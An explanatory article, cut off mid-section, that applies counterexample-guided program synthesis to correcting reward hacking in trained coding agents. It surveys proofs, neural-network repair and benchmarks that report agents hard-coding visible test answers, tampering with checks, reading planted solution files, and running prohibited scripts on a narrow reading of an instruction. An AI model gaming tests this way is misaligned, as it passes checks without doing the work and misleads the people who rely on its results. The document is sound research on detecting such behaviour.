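# Counterexample-guided synthesis as a template for correcting reward hacking in trained agents

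## Counterexample-guided synthesis and reward hacking explained

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) is a method for writing programs automatically. A learner proposes a program, an oracle looks for an input that makes the program fail, and the learner tries again with that input added to the cases it must handle correctly. The loop ends when the oracle finds no further failure. Reward hacking happens when an AI system that learns by trial and error from a numerical reward finds behaviour that earns the reward without doing the job its designers wanted.

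A developer whose agent games its reward could use the CEGIS loop by finding episodes in which the agent cheats, training the agent against them, and searching for more. CEGIS has guarantees when it is used to synthesize programs. Whether any of them carry over to training an agent depends on how well the parts of the loop match the parts of a training run.

### Program synthesis and the CEGIS loop

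Program synthesis is the task of constructing a program that provably meets a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Alonzo Church posed the problem for circuits in 1957. Deductive methods extract the program from a mathematical proof. Inductive methods generalize from examples of correct and incorrect behaviour, much as machine learning does, but on their own they don't guarantee that the program is correct on other inputs.

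*Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) combined an inductive method with a check over all inputs. Its system, SKETCH, takes a partial program with holes left by the programmer, together with a slower program that is plainly correct, and must fill the holes so that the two programs agree on every input. *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) gives a very small case in which the partial program computes x × ??, where ?? is the hole, and the result must equal x + x. If the only example so far is x = 0, any constant passes, so the learner may well fill the hole with 7. The check then finds x = 1, where 7 is wrong, and once that input is added to the examples, only 2 passes.

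In symbols, let P(x) be the output of the slow program on input x, and S(x, c) the output of the partial program when the constants c fill its holes. The system needs a c that satisfies

∃c ∀x : P(x) = S(x, c)

The "for all x" is what makes this hard, since even simple sketches can have 2^32 possible inputs. The 2006 algorithm never loads all of them into the search for c. It keeps a short list E of inputs, beginning with one chosen at random, and alternates between two searches:

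1. Find constants c for which P(x) = S(x, c) on every x in E. If there are none, stop, because no way of filling the holes can work.
2. Find an input x for which P(x) ≠ S(x, c). If there is none, stop, because c is correct. Otherwise add x to E and go back to step 1.

A SAT solver carries out each search. Given a formula in true-or-false variables, it either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. Both stopping conditions depend on the second result.

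The most demanding test in the 2006 paper was the AES encryption standard, where the system had to find lookup tables containing 32,768 unknown bits. It took 655 rounds and about an hour. Two years later, *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures*, by Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík, described the same algorithm under the name CEGIS (the original had called it "counterexample-driven") and pointed out that those 655 inputs came from a space of 2^256. Counterexamples are efficient because each one, by construction, covers a case that the stored inputs missed. Solar-Lezama presents the idea that a few inputs suffice as an empirical hypothesis, and he reports an exception. When the target program was a lookup table for adding two 4-bit numbers, the loop had to go through every possible input, which makes sense if each input reveals only one entry of the table.

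Jha and Seshia (2015) describe the parts of the loop in general terms in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*. The learner proposes programs from a *candidate class*, the set of all programs it can output. For a sketch, this set contains every way of filling the holes. The *specification* determines which members of the class are correct, and there may be several. The learner gets information about the specification only through the *oracle*, which supplies *counterexamples*, cases on which the current candidate violates the specification. The learner in SKETCH is also *consistent*, meaning that each new candidate is correct on all the counterexamples seen so far.

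An oracle's failure to return a counterexample proves the program correct only if the oracle must return one whenever one exists. Jha and Seshia call a request to such an oracle a correctness query, and distinguish it from a weaker counterexample query, to which the oracle returns a counterexample if it can find one. Their standard model of CEGIS uses the weaker query, so a reply without a counterexample shows only that a search failed. Jha and Seshia (2014) note in *Are There Good Mistakes?* that the loop is sure to end with the correct program when the class of candidate programs is finite, but may run forever when it is infinite.

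### A three-bit example

In a small example, programs read three bits and either accept or reject, so there are eight possible inputs, from 000 to 111. The intended rule is to accept exactly when the first bit is 1. The learner does not know this rule and can output only six programs, each of which checks a single bit. "First bit" accepts when the first bit is 1, "not first bit" accepts when it is 0, and the other four do the same for the second and third bits.

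The learner has no examples to satisfy yet, so it can start with any program, and it proposes "second bit". That program rejects 100, which the rule accepts, so the oracle returns 100 with the label "accept". "Third bit" and "not first bit" also reject 100, so this counterexample rules them out too. The learner next proposes "not third bit", which accepts 100 but rejects 111, so the oracle returns 111 with the label "accept". "Not second bit" also rejects 111, which leaves "first bit" as the only program that accepts both inputs. The learner proposes it, and the oracle compares it with the rule on all eight inputs and finds no counterexample.

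Two labelled inputs were enough here because the candidate class was small. A learner free to output any function of three bits could accept 100 and 111, reject everything else, and still be wrong about 101 and 110.

The oracle in this example also returns the correct answer with the failing input. Jha and Seshia remark that a counterexample need not come with this label in general, and the learner may have to ask for it separately. A missing label does not matter when answers are yes or no, since the right answer is whichever one the program did not give. But when an agent has spent an hour editing files, we can know that it cheated without knowing what a good solution would have looked like.

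### Reinforcement learning and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by letting it act and scoring the result. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions. In a language model, the policy is the probability of each possible next piece of text, which the network's parameters determine. In each *episode*, the agent attempts a task and receives a number, the *reward*, which is the only way the designers' wishes enter the process. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make actions from high-reward episodes more probable and actions from low-reward episodes less probable. Over many updates, the agent comes to behave in ways that tend to earn reward.

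In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer and returns the reward. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes RLVR as essential to training reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, particularly in mathematics and programming, where success is often binary. Coding agents are usually trained in the setup that *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes. The agent gets a snapshot of a software project and a report of a problem to fix, and it earns the reward if its fix passes a hidden test suite.

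The *grader* is the component that assigns reward in training. It may be a test suite, some other program, or a model that scores answers. Many papers call it a verifier, which is confusing because in program synthesis a verifier is the component that finds counterexamples. The grader stands in for the *intended task*, which is what the designers want done, whether or not anyone has written it down as a checkable specification. A *reward hack* is behaviour that the grader rewards but the intended task forbids. Khalifa and colleagues set the proxy reward to 1 if the tests pass and the true reward to 1 if the agent has really solved the problem. They define a hack as any attempt with proxy reward 1 and true reward 0.

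Hard-coding the visible tests is a simple example of reward hacking. Suppose a coding agent has to write a function that returns the nth prime number, and it can see three tests, which expect 2 for n = 1, 11 for n = 5 and 29 for n = 10. The agent can write three branches that return exactly those values. The function then passes every visible test but is useless for any other n.

Khalifa and colleagues observed models learning this habit. They built an environment around an arithmetic puzzle in which a model could either find the answer or tamper with the files that defined and checked the problem. They fine-tuned models on example solutions, about 1.2% of which cheated, and then applied RLVR. Afterwards they gave the models HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, with up to three tests visible per problem. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share with hard-coded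 answers, such as values copied from the tests, rose from 0.04 to 0.41 for one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The hacks in the training environment had involved overriding the checks or changing the problem, not hard-coding answers, so the models seem to have carried over a readiness to exploit tests more than a specific technique.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures reward hacking as the gap between an agent's pass rate on visible tests and its pass rate on held-out tests that combine the same features. Every frontier agent tested passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap persisted. This measure is easy to compute and needs no judge. However, it also picks up ordinary bugs, as Khalifa and colleagues point out, because a program with a bug can pass the visible tests and fail the held-out ones. They therefore had a second language model read each solution and decide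 whether it was a hack.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) needs no judge because it plants the exploit in advance. Each of its 89 command-line and coding tasks has an added directory containing the reference solution and the tests, and automatic monitors record any access to those files. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened them in 34.5% of runs when given no instruction about unintended solutions, and in 15.9% when given a general warning to avoid them. Roth and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds because the monitors cannot detect exploits that nobody planted. However, a run counts toward these rates as soon as the agent opens a planted file, whether or not it then passes.

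Hacking rates vary widely between benchmarks, so 34.5% should not be read as the general rate at which such agents cheat. Roth and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol and three other models on two further benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the written specification and an agent can pass only by special-casing them, the four models hacked 78 to 100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie they hacked at most 2%. The figures are from August 2026 and may already be out of date. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relayed a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

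### How the parts correspond

The table sets the parts of CEGIS beside their nearest equivalents in the training of an agent.

| CEGIS | Three-bit example | Trained coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Program | "Second bit" | Policy |
| Candidate class | Six single-bit programs | Policies that training can produce |
| Specification | Accept exactly when the first bit is 1 | Intended task |
| Oracle | Comparison with the rule on all eight inputs | Whatever finds the hacks: a human reader, a monitoring model, hidden tests, planted files |
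| Counterexample | 100, accept | An episode in which the agent hacks |
| Synthesis step | Choose a program that fits every counterexample so far | Training update |

The grader has no row of its own because CEGIS does not separate it from the specification. In RLVR the two can differ, and reward hacking occurs where they do. In the three-bit example, suppose the grader tests only 000, 001, 110 and 111, the inputs whose first two bits agree. "Second bit" then earns full reward, although it is the wrong program. An oracle that consulted only this grader would find no counterexample, so the input that exposes the error, 100, would have to come from somewhere else.

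Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) is a method for automatically checking system designs, and Solar-Lezama acknowledges an intellectual debt to it. CEGAR adds a test of whether a reported failure is real. If it isn't, the loop corrects the simplified model that produced the report and leaves the system unchanged. For a trained agent, this would mean repairing the grader or the monitor instead of the policy.

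The theorems about CEGIS concern programs and specifications, so they apply to a trained agent only by analogy. The analogy is weak in two places.

SKETCH requires a reference program as its specification, and both of its searches depend on it. Even in program synthesis, complete specifications are often unavailable or difficult to write, as Jha and Seshia observed in 2014. For an agent, much of the intended task exists only in the minds of the people who set it. One of the runs that Roth and colleagues published shows the difficulty. With no warning in its prompt, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 read a planted test file that contained the full reference solution and matched its own program to it. It then told the user what it had done and offered to redo the work without the file. The benchmark scores this as a hack. A note in the directory identified the files as solutions and tests for validating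 the benchmark, but the task had not ruled out using them, and a user who only wanted a working program might have been happy with the result.

An explicit prohibition helps but does not cover every case. When the prompt told agents not to read the directory's contents, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 ran the scripts in it, then wrote in its reasoning that the instruction did not forbid running them.

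A vague specification also produces unreliable labels. Formal synthesis normally assumes that the labels on its examples are correct. The model that judged solutions for Khalifa and colleagues agreed with human annotators at a Cohen's kappa between 0.60 and 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Although that is respectable for a classifier, an oracle of that quality would give the learner some wrong counterexamples, and in the three-bit example a single wrong label could permanently eliminate "first bit".

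The training update is the other place where the analogy is weak. In CEGIS, the solver rejects any candidate that fails a stored counterexample and searches the whole candidate class for one that fits them all. An update to a neural network makes some behaviour less probable, starting from the current parameters, and does not check the result against every earlier counterexample. Khalifa and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever their system detected a hack. With the penalty, the model ended up hacking in less than 20% of evaluation cases, compared with 96% without it. The mild penalty may have limited the improvement, since a penalized hack still earned more than an honest failure. Even so, a consistent learner would have had to get every stored case right.

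If a SAT solver finds no way to fill the holes in a sketch, none exists, and the programmer knows to rewrite the sketch. But when an agent keeps hacking after many rounds of training, the developer cannot tell whether the network is unable to represent a policy that does the intended task or whether training failed to find one.

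## Checking whether the convergence guarantee applies to a trained agent

CEGIS provably ends with a correct program when the candidate class is finite. The proof is only a few lines long, and nearly every line relies on a separate assumption about the class, the learner or the oracle. A trained agent violates most of these assumptions, though some violations matter much more than others.

### The proof for a finite class

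Suppose the candidate class is finite and contains at least one correct program. Suppose also that the learner is consistent, that every counterexample the oracle returns is real, and that the oracle returns one whenever one exists. The survivors are the programs that are correct on all the counterexamples so far, so at the start they include every program in the class.

1. The learner proposes a survivor, because it is consistent.
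2. If the oracle returns a counterexample, the proposed program fails on it. That program stops being a survivor, so the number of survivors falls by at least one.
3. A correct program passes every real counterexample, so it remains a survivor throughout.
4. The number of survivors therefore falls with each counterexample but never reaches zero. Since the class is finite, with |C| members, the oracle can return at most |C| − 1 counterexamples.
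5. When the oracle returns nothing, the current program is correct, because the oracle would have found a counterexample if there were one.

Only the last step needs the oracle to be a *complete verifier*, a search procedure that always finds a counterexample if one exists. A *falsifier* also returns only real counterexamples, but it may overlook some. With a falsifier, the first four steps still hold, so the loop is still guaranteed to end, but it may end on a wrong program. If the class contains no correct program, step 3 fails, so the surviving candidates can run out, and the learner can then report that no candidate works.

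For the six single-bit programs, the bound is five counterexamples, but the actual worst case is three. Exactly three of the six programs accept any given input, one from each pair of opposites, so the first counterexample always eliminates three. That leaves at most two wrong programs, and eliminating each takes at most one more counterexample.

Other classes do reach the bound. One such class contains a program that rejects every input and, for each of n inputs, a program that accepts only that input. If the correct program is the one that rejects everything and the learner tries it last, each counterexample eliminates only one program, so the loop needs n counterexamples. An agent with many unrelated hacks could be in a similar position, since an example of one hack might not help correct the others.

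Even where the theorem applies, the bound is a poor predictor of how many rounds the loop needs. The AES sketch had 2^32,768 possible fillings, but the loop finished in only 655 rounds.

Consistency gives a second bound, which depends on the number of inputs instead of the number of programs. A consistent learner never fails twice on the same input, so if there are finitely many inputs, the oracle eventually has no new counterexamples to return, however large the class of programs is. The proofs about neural networks use the same idea.

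### Infinite classes and convergence in the limit

If the class of candidate programs is infinite, the first three steps of the proof still hold, but the counting argument in step 4 fails. Suppose the inputs are the natural numbers, starting from 0. The candidates are "accept everything", which is the correct program, and, for each k, "accept the numbers below k". A learner that always proposes the smallest k that fits the counterexamples so far begins with k = 0, which accepts nothing. The oracle returns 0, so the learner moves to k = 1. The oracle then returns 1, the learner moves to k = 2, and the process never ends.

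The oracle here works correctly and the learner is consistent, but the learner adds one case at a time, as the agent with the hard-coded prime numbers did. A learner that tried "accept everything" first would finish at once. The proof for finite classes holds for any order of candidates, but in an infinite class the order in which the learner tries them can determine whether the loop ends.

Jha and Seshia therefore study a weaker goal from the theory of language learning. A learner *converges in the limit* if, after some finite number of rounds, its proposal is correct and never changes again. The learner does not have to detect that this has happened. Suppose a learner receives the members of an unknown finite set one by one and always guesses that the set contains exactly the members seen so far. Once every member has appeared, the guess is correct and never changes again, but the learner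 can't tell whether another new member is still to come.

In their model, a counterexample is always an input that the candidate accepts and the target forbids. A candidate that accepts too little never produces one, so the learner also needs a stream of positive examples, inputs that the target accepts. A developer whose only oracle was a hack detector would have the same problem, because an agent that refused every task would never hack and the detector would not flag it.

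Convergence in the limit would not help a developer much anyway, because nobody could tell from the loop itself whether it had already produced a good agent.

Convergence also depends on how much memory the learner has. A finite-memory learner in Jha and Seshia's model works from its previous candidate, the newest examples and a fixed amount of extra storage. They show that such a learner cannot identify some families of targets when the counterexamples are arbitrary, although a learner with unlimited memory can. Their proof uses two kinds of sets of numbers. Sets of the first kind are infinite and contain only powers of two. Sets of the second kind are finite and contain at least one number of the form 3 × 2^k, possibly along with some powers of two.

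As long as only powers of two arrive, the target may be one of the infinite sets, so the learner must eventually settle on an infinite set. After that, another power of two from that set, say 64, does not change its state. If 48 (3 × 16) then arrives, the target must be finite, and the learner has to determine exactly which powers of two belong to it. Its state is the same whether or not it saw 64, so it gives the same answer for two different targets and is wrong about one. A learner that had kept every example could check whether 64 was among them.

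The learner already handled the lost example correctly when that example arrived. This is a reason for developers to keep old episodes even after the agent seems to have stopped failing on them. Disk space is cheap, so developers' records need not be as limited as this learner's memory, but the network's parameters retain only what training has left in them.

### Repairing a neural network as an optimization problem

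The theorems so far concern programs. The closest results for trained models come from neural network repair, which changes a trained network to satisfy a formal specification it violates. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) examines whether the counterexample loop always terminates when the candidate is a network. The paper notes that the termination results for program synthesis do not transfer, because they assume finitely many inputs and a network usually takes real numbers.

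Let θ stand for the network's parameters and X for the set of inputs that the specification covers. Let g(θ, x) be a number that is zero or more when the network's output on x is acceptable and negative when it isn't, with larger violations giving lower values. Let J(θ) measure what the repair costs, for example the training loss or the distance from the original parameters. The repair problem is then

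minimize J(θ) subject to g(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every x in X

This is a robust optimization problem, one whose constraints must hold for every member of an infinite set. The algorithm replaces the infinite set with a growing finite list:

1. Find parameters θ that minimize J while satisfying g(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every counterexample on the list.
2. Find the input x in X where g(θ, x) is lowest. If the value there is zero or more, stop. Otherwise add x to the list and go back to step 1.

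These are the two searches of SKETCH, with a cost added to the first. The second search looks for the *most-violating* counterexample, the input on which the network does worst, and the termination results depend on this choice. (Choosing counterexamples is a subject of its own. With arbitrary ones the loop can run forever even on a very simple model.)

Whenever the algorithm stops, its answer is optimal. The final parameters satisfy the specification on all of X, because the worst input satisfies it. They also have the lowest objective value of any parameters that satisfy the constraints on the list. Any other solution to the full problem must also satisfy those constraints, so its objective value cannot be lower.

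The algorithm always stops when g is linear in x and X is a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides such as a box. A linear function on a polytope takes its lowest value at a corner, and there are finitely many corners, so after finitely many rounds the search must return a corner that is already on the list. The parameters satisfy the constraint at every listed point, so g is at least zero there and the loop ends.

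Suppose a model outputs θ − x for x between 0 and 1, and the goal is to find the smallest |θ| for which the output is never negative. With no counterexamples in the list, the solution is θ = 0. The worst input is then x = 1, where the output is −1. Adding that input to the list forces θ to be at least 1, and θ = 1 makes the model correct for every x in the interval, so one counterexample replaces infinitely many constraints.

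The argument extends to a single neuron with a common activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, because the neuron's output is monotone in each input separately. From any worst case inside a box, we can move along the first coordinate in a direction that does not raise g until we reach a side of the box, then repeat for each remaining coordinate. This leads to a corner that is at least as bad as the starting point. A box with n inputs has 2^n corners, so the loop ends, though it may take a very long time.

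The loop can be unnecessary when the worst cases are known in advance. Boetius and colleagues repaired linear regression models that predict the position of a key in a database index. Each model has one input, so every property has only two possible worst cases, and the researchers gave both directly to an optimizer. This repaired 72% of the models under the stricter error limit, while the better of two existing counterexample-guided methods repaired 58%.

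### Unbounded inputs and the case left open

If the input set is unbounded, the loop may never end. The paper's simplest example has a single parameter θ and requires, for every real number x,

max(0, θ − x) + max(0, −θ) − 1 ≥ 0

The cost is max(0, −θ), so any θ of zero or more has zero cost. Suppose the algorithm begins with θ = 0. One of the worst inputs is x = 0, where the left side equals −1. The algorithm can fix this at zero cost by raising θ to 1, but then x = 1 fails. Raising θ to 2 makes x = 2 fail, and so on. Setting θ = −1 would satisfy the requirement for every x, at a cost of 1. The algorithm never finds this solution because every round has a zero-cost repair that covers all the counterexamples on the list, and each repair moves θ further from −1.

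The paper also points out that gradient-based methods could not complete even one round of a closely related example. The function g is flat around the worst counterexamples, so its gradient doesn't indicate which way to change the parameters. Similarly, if a reinforcement learning agent hacks in every attempt at a task and every attempt receives the same penalty, the rewards don't indicate what it should do instead.

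People usually want to repair ordinary networks with bounded inputs, and Boetius and colleagues could not determine whether the loop always ends for these. The worst input of a network with several layers can lie anywhere inside the region and can move whenever the parameters change, so the argument about corners used for linear models does not apply. Their counterexample to termination does not apply either, because it needs inputs that grow without limit. In their experiments on small networks for tasks such as digit recognition and aircraft collision avoidance, the loop usually did end.

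Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin (2024) give a partial answer in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*. Their loop trains a ReLU network, uses a complete verifier to search for a violation of the required property, corrects the output at that point, adds the corrected example and some neighbours to the training data, and trains again. They accept that the loop might run forever, but argue that a sufficiently large network can satisfy the property and that results from PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning imply that the loop ends with high probability.

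That argument looks incomplete. PAC theory applies to learners that receive independent random samples, and it guarantees a small error rate on further samples from the same source. Counterexamples are not independent random samples, and this loop stops only when there are no violations. Zavatteri and colleagues left a firm guarantee for special classes of properties to later work. In a follow-up, they reported that their runs had taken between 2 and 136 rounds, the longest lasting over 14 hours, for networks of at most ten hidden layers with ten nodes each.

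The more recent *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) avoids the question by using a different kind of controller, which divides the possible states of a physical system into finitely many cells and takes one fixed action in each. A repair assigns new actions to particular cells and leaves the rest of the controller unchanged. Each new controller has to satisfy the constraints from all earlier failures.

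With finitely many cells and actions, there are only finitely many controllers, and Kresse and colleagues prove that their procedure terminates, though it may end by reporting that it found no repair. They also write, citing the 2023 paper, that repairing a network by fine-tuning gives up any guarantee of termination or progress. So the question about ordinary networks was apparently still open in November 2026.

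In practice, people limit the number of iterations. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) describes fine-tuning a network on counterexamples until a verifier accepts the network or training reaches 5,000 iterations.

### What gradient training does to the premises

The most damaging difference between CEGIS and agent training is that a trained agent need not be consistent with every example it is given. Jha and Seshia list this among the differences between formal synthesis and machine learning. A synthesizer looks for a program that agrees with all the examples, while machine learning usually minimizes a loss function and tolerates some errors.

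Suppose an agent trains on 100 tasks, one of which is a stored counterexample. A change to the policy would stop the hack, lowering the loss on that task by 1, but it would raise the loss on each of the other 99 tasks by 0.02. The total loss would rise by 0.98, so training to minimize the average loss would not favor the change. The developer can give the counterexample more weight, and a weight of 2 would be just enough for the change to lower the total. But each new counterexample then has to be traded off against the earlier ones as well as the ordinary tasks.

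The learner may now propose a program that is not a survivor in the proof's sense, so the oracle can return the same counterexample again and a round of the loop may achieve nothing. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports a failure of this kind in networks that control physical systems. Without a good starting point, training could not easily eliminate the counterexamples, and they accumulated until training failed. The remedy was to first train a controller that almost worked. This suggests that the loop is better at correcting a nearly correct policy than a bad one.

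Fixing one counterexample in a trained network can also bring back another. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) describes how this could keep a repair loop running forever. In the paper, a counterexample is a starting state from which the policy reaches an unsafe state. Running the whole episode after each small change would take a lot of computation, so Boetius and Leue train a second network, a safety critic, to predict from the starting state whether the policy will stay safe.

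The critic first learns to recognize the starting states from which the current policy fails, and the policy then changes until the critic predicts that it is safe. If the new policy fails from other starting states, the critic trains on those and may stop recognizing the old ones. The policy can then return to its original parameters, and the cycle repeats. Boetius and Leue propose keeping earlier unsafe episodes in the critic's training data, though they did not test the algorithm in experiments.

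Keeping the old episodes makes them available for training, but doesn't guarantee that the network will still fit them after an update. The finite-memory learner in Jha and Seshia's model also loses information about the past, but by definition its new candidate fits every earlier example.

A developer could enforce consistency by running every stored task after each update and keeping only versions of the agent that pass them all. Steps 1 and 2 of the proof would then hold for the kept versions, as long as the developer can reliably tell when a version passes. But training might keep producing agents that fail, and this would not prove that no agent can pass.

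The candidate class is technically finite, because a computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits. A network with seven billion parameters of 16 bits each has at most 2^112,000,000,000 settings. This bound is too large to be useful in practice, but so was the bound for AES. A greater obstacle than the size of the class is that training, unlike the solver in SKETCH, cannot search all of it, so the policies training can reach depend on its initial parameters and update rule.

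Random behaviour causes a different problem by making "fails" ambiguous. A program in a sketch is either right or wrong on a given input, but an agent that samples its actions may hack in one attempt at a task and solve the same task honestly in the next. Boetius and Leue avoid this ambiguity by assuming that both the policy and its environment are deterministic.

If a correct policy is one that never hacks, the candidate class may not contain one. A language model normally gives every next piece of text, and therefore every hack, some positive probability, unless the sampling procedure cuts off the unlikely options. The third step of the proof would then have no correct program to protect. A more realistic specification would set a limit, such as hacking in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts at any task. But then neither a single hack nor a run without one would show whether the policy meets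 the specification. An agent that hacks a task 1% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 independent attempts without hacking.

The premises about the oracle are also in doubt, since no complete verifier exists for a coding agent's behaviour. The repair algorithm would need an even stronger oracle, because finding the most-violating counterexample requires a numerical measure of how bad each hack is and a search over every task the agent might receive.

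One part of the proof does carry over. If the agent passes a task by deleting the failing test, and the intended task forbids this, the current policy is not hack-free. This conclusion needs only one real counterexample, so it holds even if the oracle's search is very incomplete and misses other hacks. It also doesn't depend on the size of the candidate class or on what the learner remembers.

A stored counterexample in CEGIS constrains every later program, but a recorded episode of reward hacking is evidence only about the policy that produced it. After an update, the developer has to run the task again, probably many times, to find out whether the new policy still hacks it.

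## Finding an oracle that can see what the grader misses

The counterexample loop needs episodes in which the agent hacks, and the grader cannot supply them because every reward hack is a *false pass* of the grader, meaning bad behaviour that a check accepts. (A *false alarm* is good behaviour that a check rejects.) An oracle that used only the grader would accept every hack, just as it would have accepted "second bit" in the three-bit example. The loop would then end with the agent judged correct, even if it had hacked every task.

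Searching for longer with the same grader does not help. A falsifier that misses a bug may find it with more time or different inputs, but a grader that accepts a hack will normally accept it every time. Training also makes the grader less useful as an oracle, because updates remove the failures it detects, and the failures that remain are increasingly ones it accepts.

The oracle therefore has to reject at least some of the episodes that the grader wrongly accepts. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this. Suppose that out of 1,000 episodes, 900 are good, 60 are failures that the grader rejects and 40 are hacks that it accepts. A copy of the grader judges 960 episodes correctly but catches no hacks. Another oracle might catch 30 of the hacks and misjudge 50 of the other episodes. It judges only 940 correctly, but it gives the developer hacks to train against.

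If the developer adds the oracle's verdict to the reward, the oracle becomes part of the grader. A hack that passes both checks then earns full reward and produces no counterexample.

### What it means when an oracle finds nothing

A falsifier can answer Jha and Seshia's counterexample queries, but a correctness query needs a complete verifier. To repair a digit-recognition network, Boetius and colleagues ran a falsifier until it found no more counterexamples, then switched to a complete verifier. The falsifier was about ten times faster, but the verifier often found counterexamples the falsifier had missed, so several more rounds of repair followed.

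A developer of coding agents has no complete verifier to switch to, and has to solve two problems that a SAT solver handles together: finding a task on which the agent misbehaves, and recognizing the misbehaviour. Jha and Seshia's *membership query*, in which the learner submits one example and the oracle returns its label, covers only recognition. Test suites and model judges work this way, so the developer has to search for hacks by running the agent on many tasks. Because these oracles often raise false alarms, they do not even qualify as falsifiers, whose counterexamples are always real.

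Another of Jha and Seshia's queries suggests a way to use scarce human attention. In a *distinguishing-input query*, the learner submits its current program and the examples so far, and the oracle looks for a different program that also fits those examples, along with an input on which the two programs disagree. This is useful when checking a program against the full specification is too hard. Similarly, a developer could take two solutions that pass the same tests and find an input on which their outputs differ. A person could then judge which output is right without reading either program.

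### Comparing the candidate oracles

| Oracle | What it can catch | Typical errors | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Answers that fit only the visible tests | Accepts hacks that exploit gaps common to both sets of tests | Writing the tests |
| Reference solution | Wrong behaviour on inputs that no test covers | Flags valid alternatives | A trusted solution for every task |
| Exact process check | Bad reasons for a right answer | Inherits any fault in the formal definition | A task simple enough to compute the truth |
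| Model judge | Cheating that is visible in the code or transcript | Accepts plausible mistakes | A model call for each episode |
| People | Violations that nobody wrote down | Inconsistent or mistaken verdicts | Expert time |

Held-out tests are the simplest option. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 programming problems and withheld 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. On the 145 problems with clear specifications, six of Claude Code's solutions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. One contained hard-coded answers, three used heuristics that did not solve the general problem, and two were honest attempts. Three more heuristic solutions passed the hidden tests too. The hidden tests came from the same suite as the visible ones, and that suite covered some kinds of input poorly.

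A fixed set of hidden tests also differs from a CEGIS oracle, which searches for an input on which the current program fails. *TestJack* (2026) measured the effect of this difference on coding benchmarks. SWE-ABS, which strengthened each test suite before seeing any solutions, refuted 8.5% of the solutions that had passed the benchmark. A method that wrote tests after reading each solution refuted 63.6%. A fuller audit confirmed only about half of each method's refutations, so the second method found many more real errors but also raised many more false alarms.

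A developer who has a reference solution can compare the agent's code with it on new inputs. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked models to write wrong patches that would pass the tests of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. For each task, another model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan compared the results with those of the reference patch. The tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference in 22.4% of the tasks when Claude Sonnet 4 was the attacker, and in 57.8% when the attacker was the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model calls for these checks cost $14.36.

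The comparison also kept the audit from counting correct fixes that the attackers had mistaken for exploits. When Rajan hid the reference from Claude Sonnet 5.5, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" were the correct fix.

A difference from the reference is not always an error, though. Rajan checked 873 passing solutions from the training data of an open coding agent. Of these, 60.7% behaved differently from the reference on some input, and 19.4% did so on an input that the task description covered. A model reviewing the cases classified only 6.9% of the solutions as wrong. In 15 of the harmless cases, the agent's solution followed the task description more closely than the reference did.

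Model judges are good at detecting blatant cheating. In Gabor and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 caught every known hack and raised one false alarm on the clear problems. The evidence is limited, since there were only 12 confirmed hacks and the reviewers mostly examined solutions that some check had already flagged.

Judges do much worse on plausible mistakes by strong models. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, asked judges to tell correct programs from wrong ones that had passed a weak test suite. Zhang measured AUC, the probability that a judge ranks a random correct program above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. On programs by models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, GPT-5.6 scored about 0.96 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 0.89. When judging their own programs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 0.62 and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, another large model, scored 0.64.

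The two large models judged each other's programs no better than their own, so the difficulty seems to come from the programs and not from leniency toward their own work. The comparison covers only short Python problems, but it suggests that a judge's accuracy on a weak model's hacks is a poor predictor of its accuracy on a stronger model's.

A developer might instead ask a model to write tests and then run them. Of 105 model-written tests that Rajan could check, 65 failed on the reference solution, so they would have rejected correct work. The developer can filter out such tests by first running each new one on the reference solution.

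People can judge work against requirements that nobody has written down, but their verdicts also need checking. In Zhang's first manual audit of 24 false passes, 8 verdicts depended on faults in the tests. A second check also failed after evidence overturned 6 of its 20 verdicts. Human review also takes a lot of work. According to Rajan, the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 tasks, and a model could still hack 23 of the 100 repaired tasks that Rajan sampled.

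### An experiment with an exact oracle

For most tasks, nobody can compute the true reward, so it is hard to measure how a faulty grader affects training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) introduces a task whose true reward a program can compute exactly. The task uses authorization policies, which are lists of rules that allow or block a request, such as an AI agent's attempt to send an email. Each policy uses ten features of the request, including the user's role, the destination and whether the message contains credentials. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a computer to evaluate them all.

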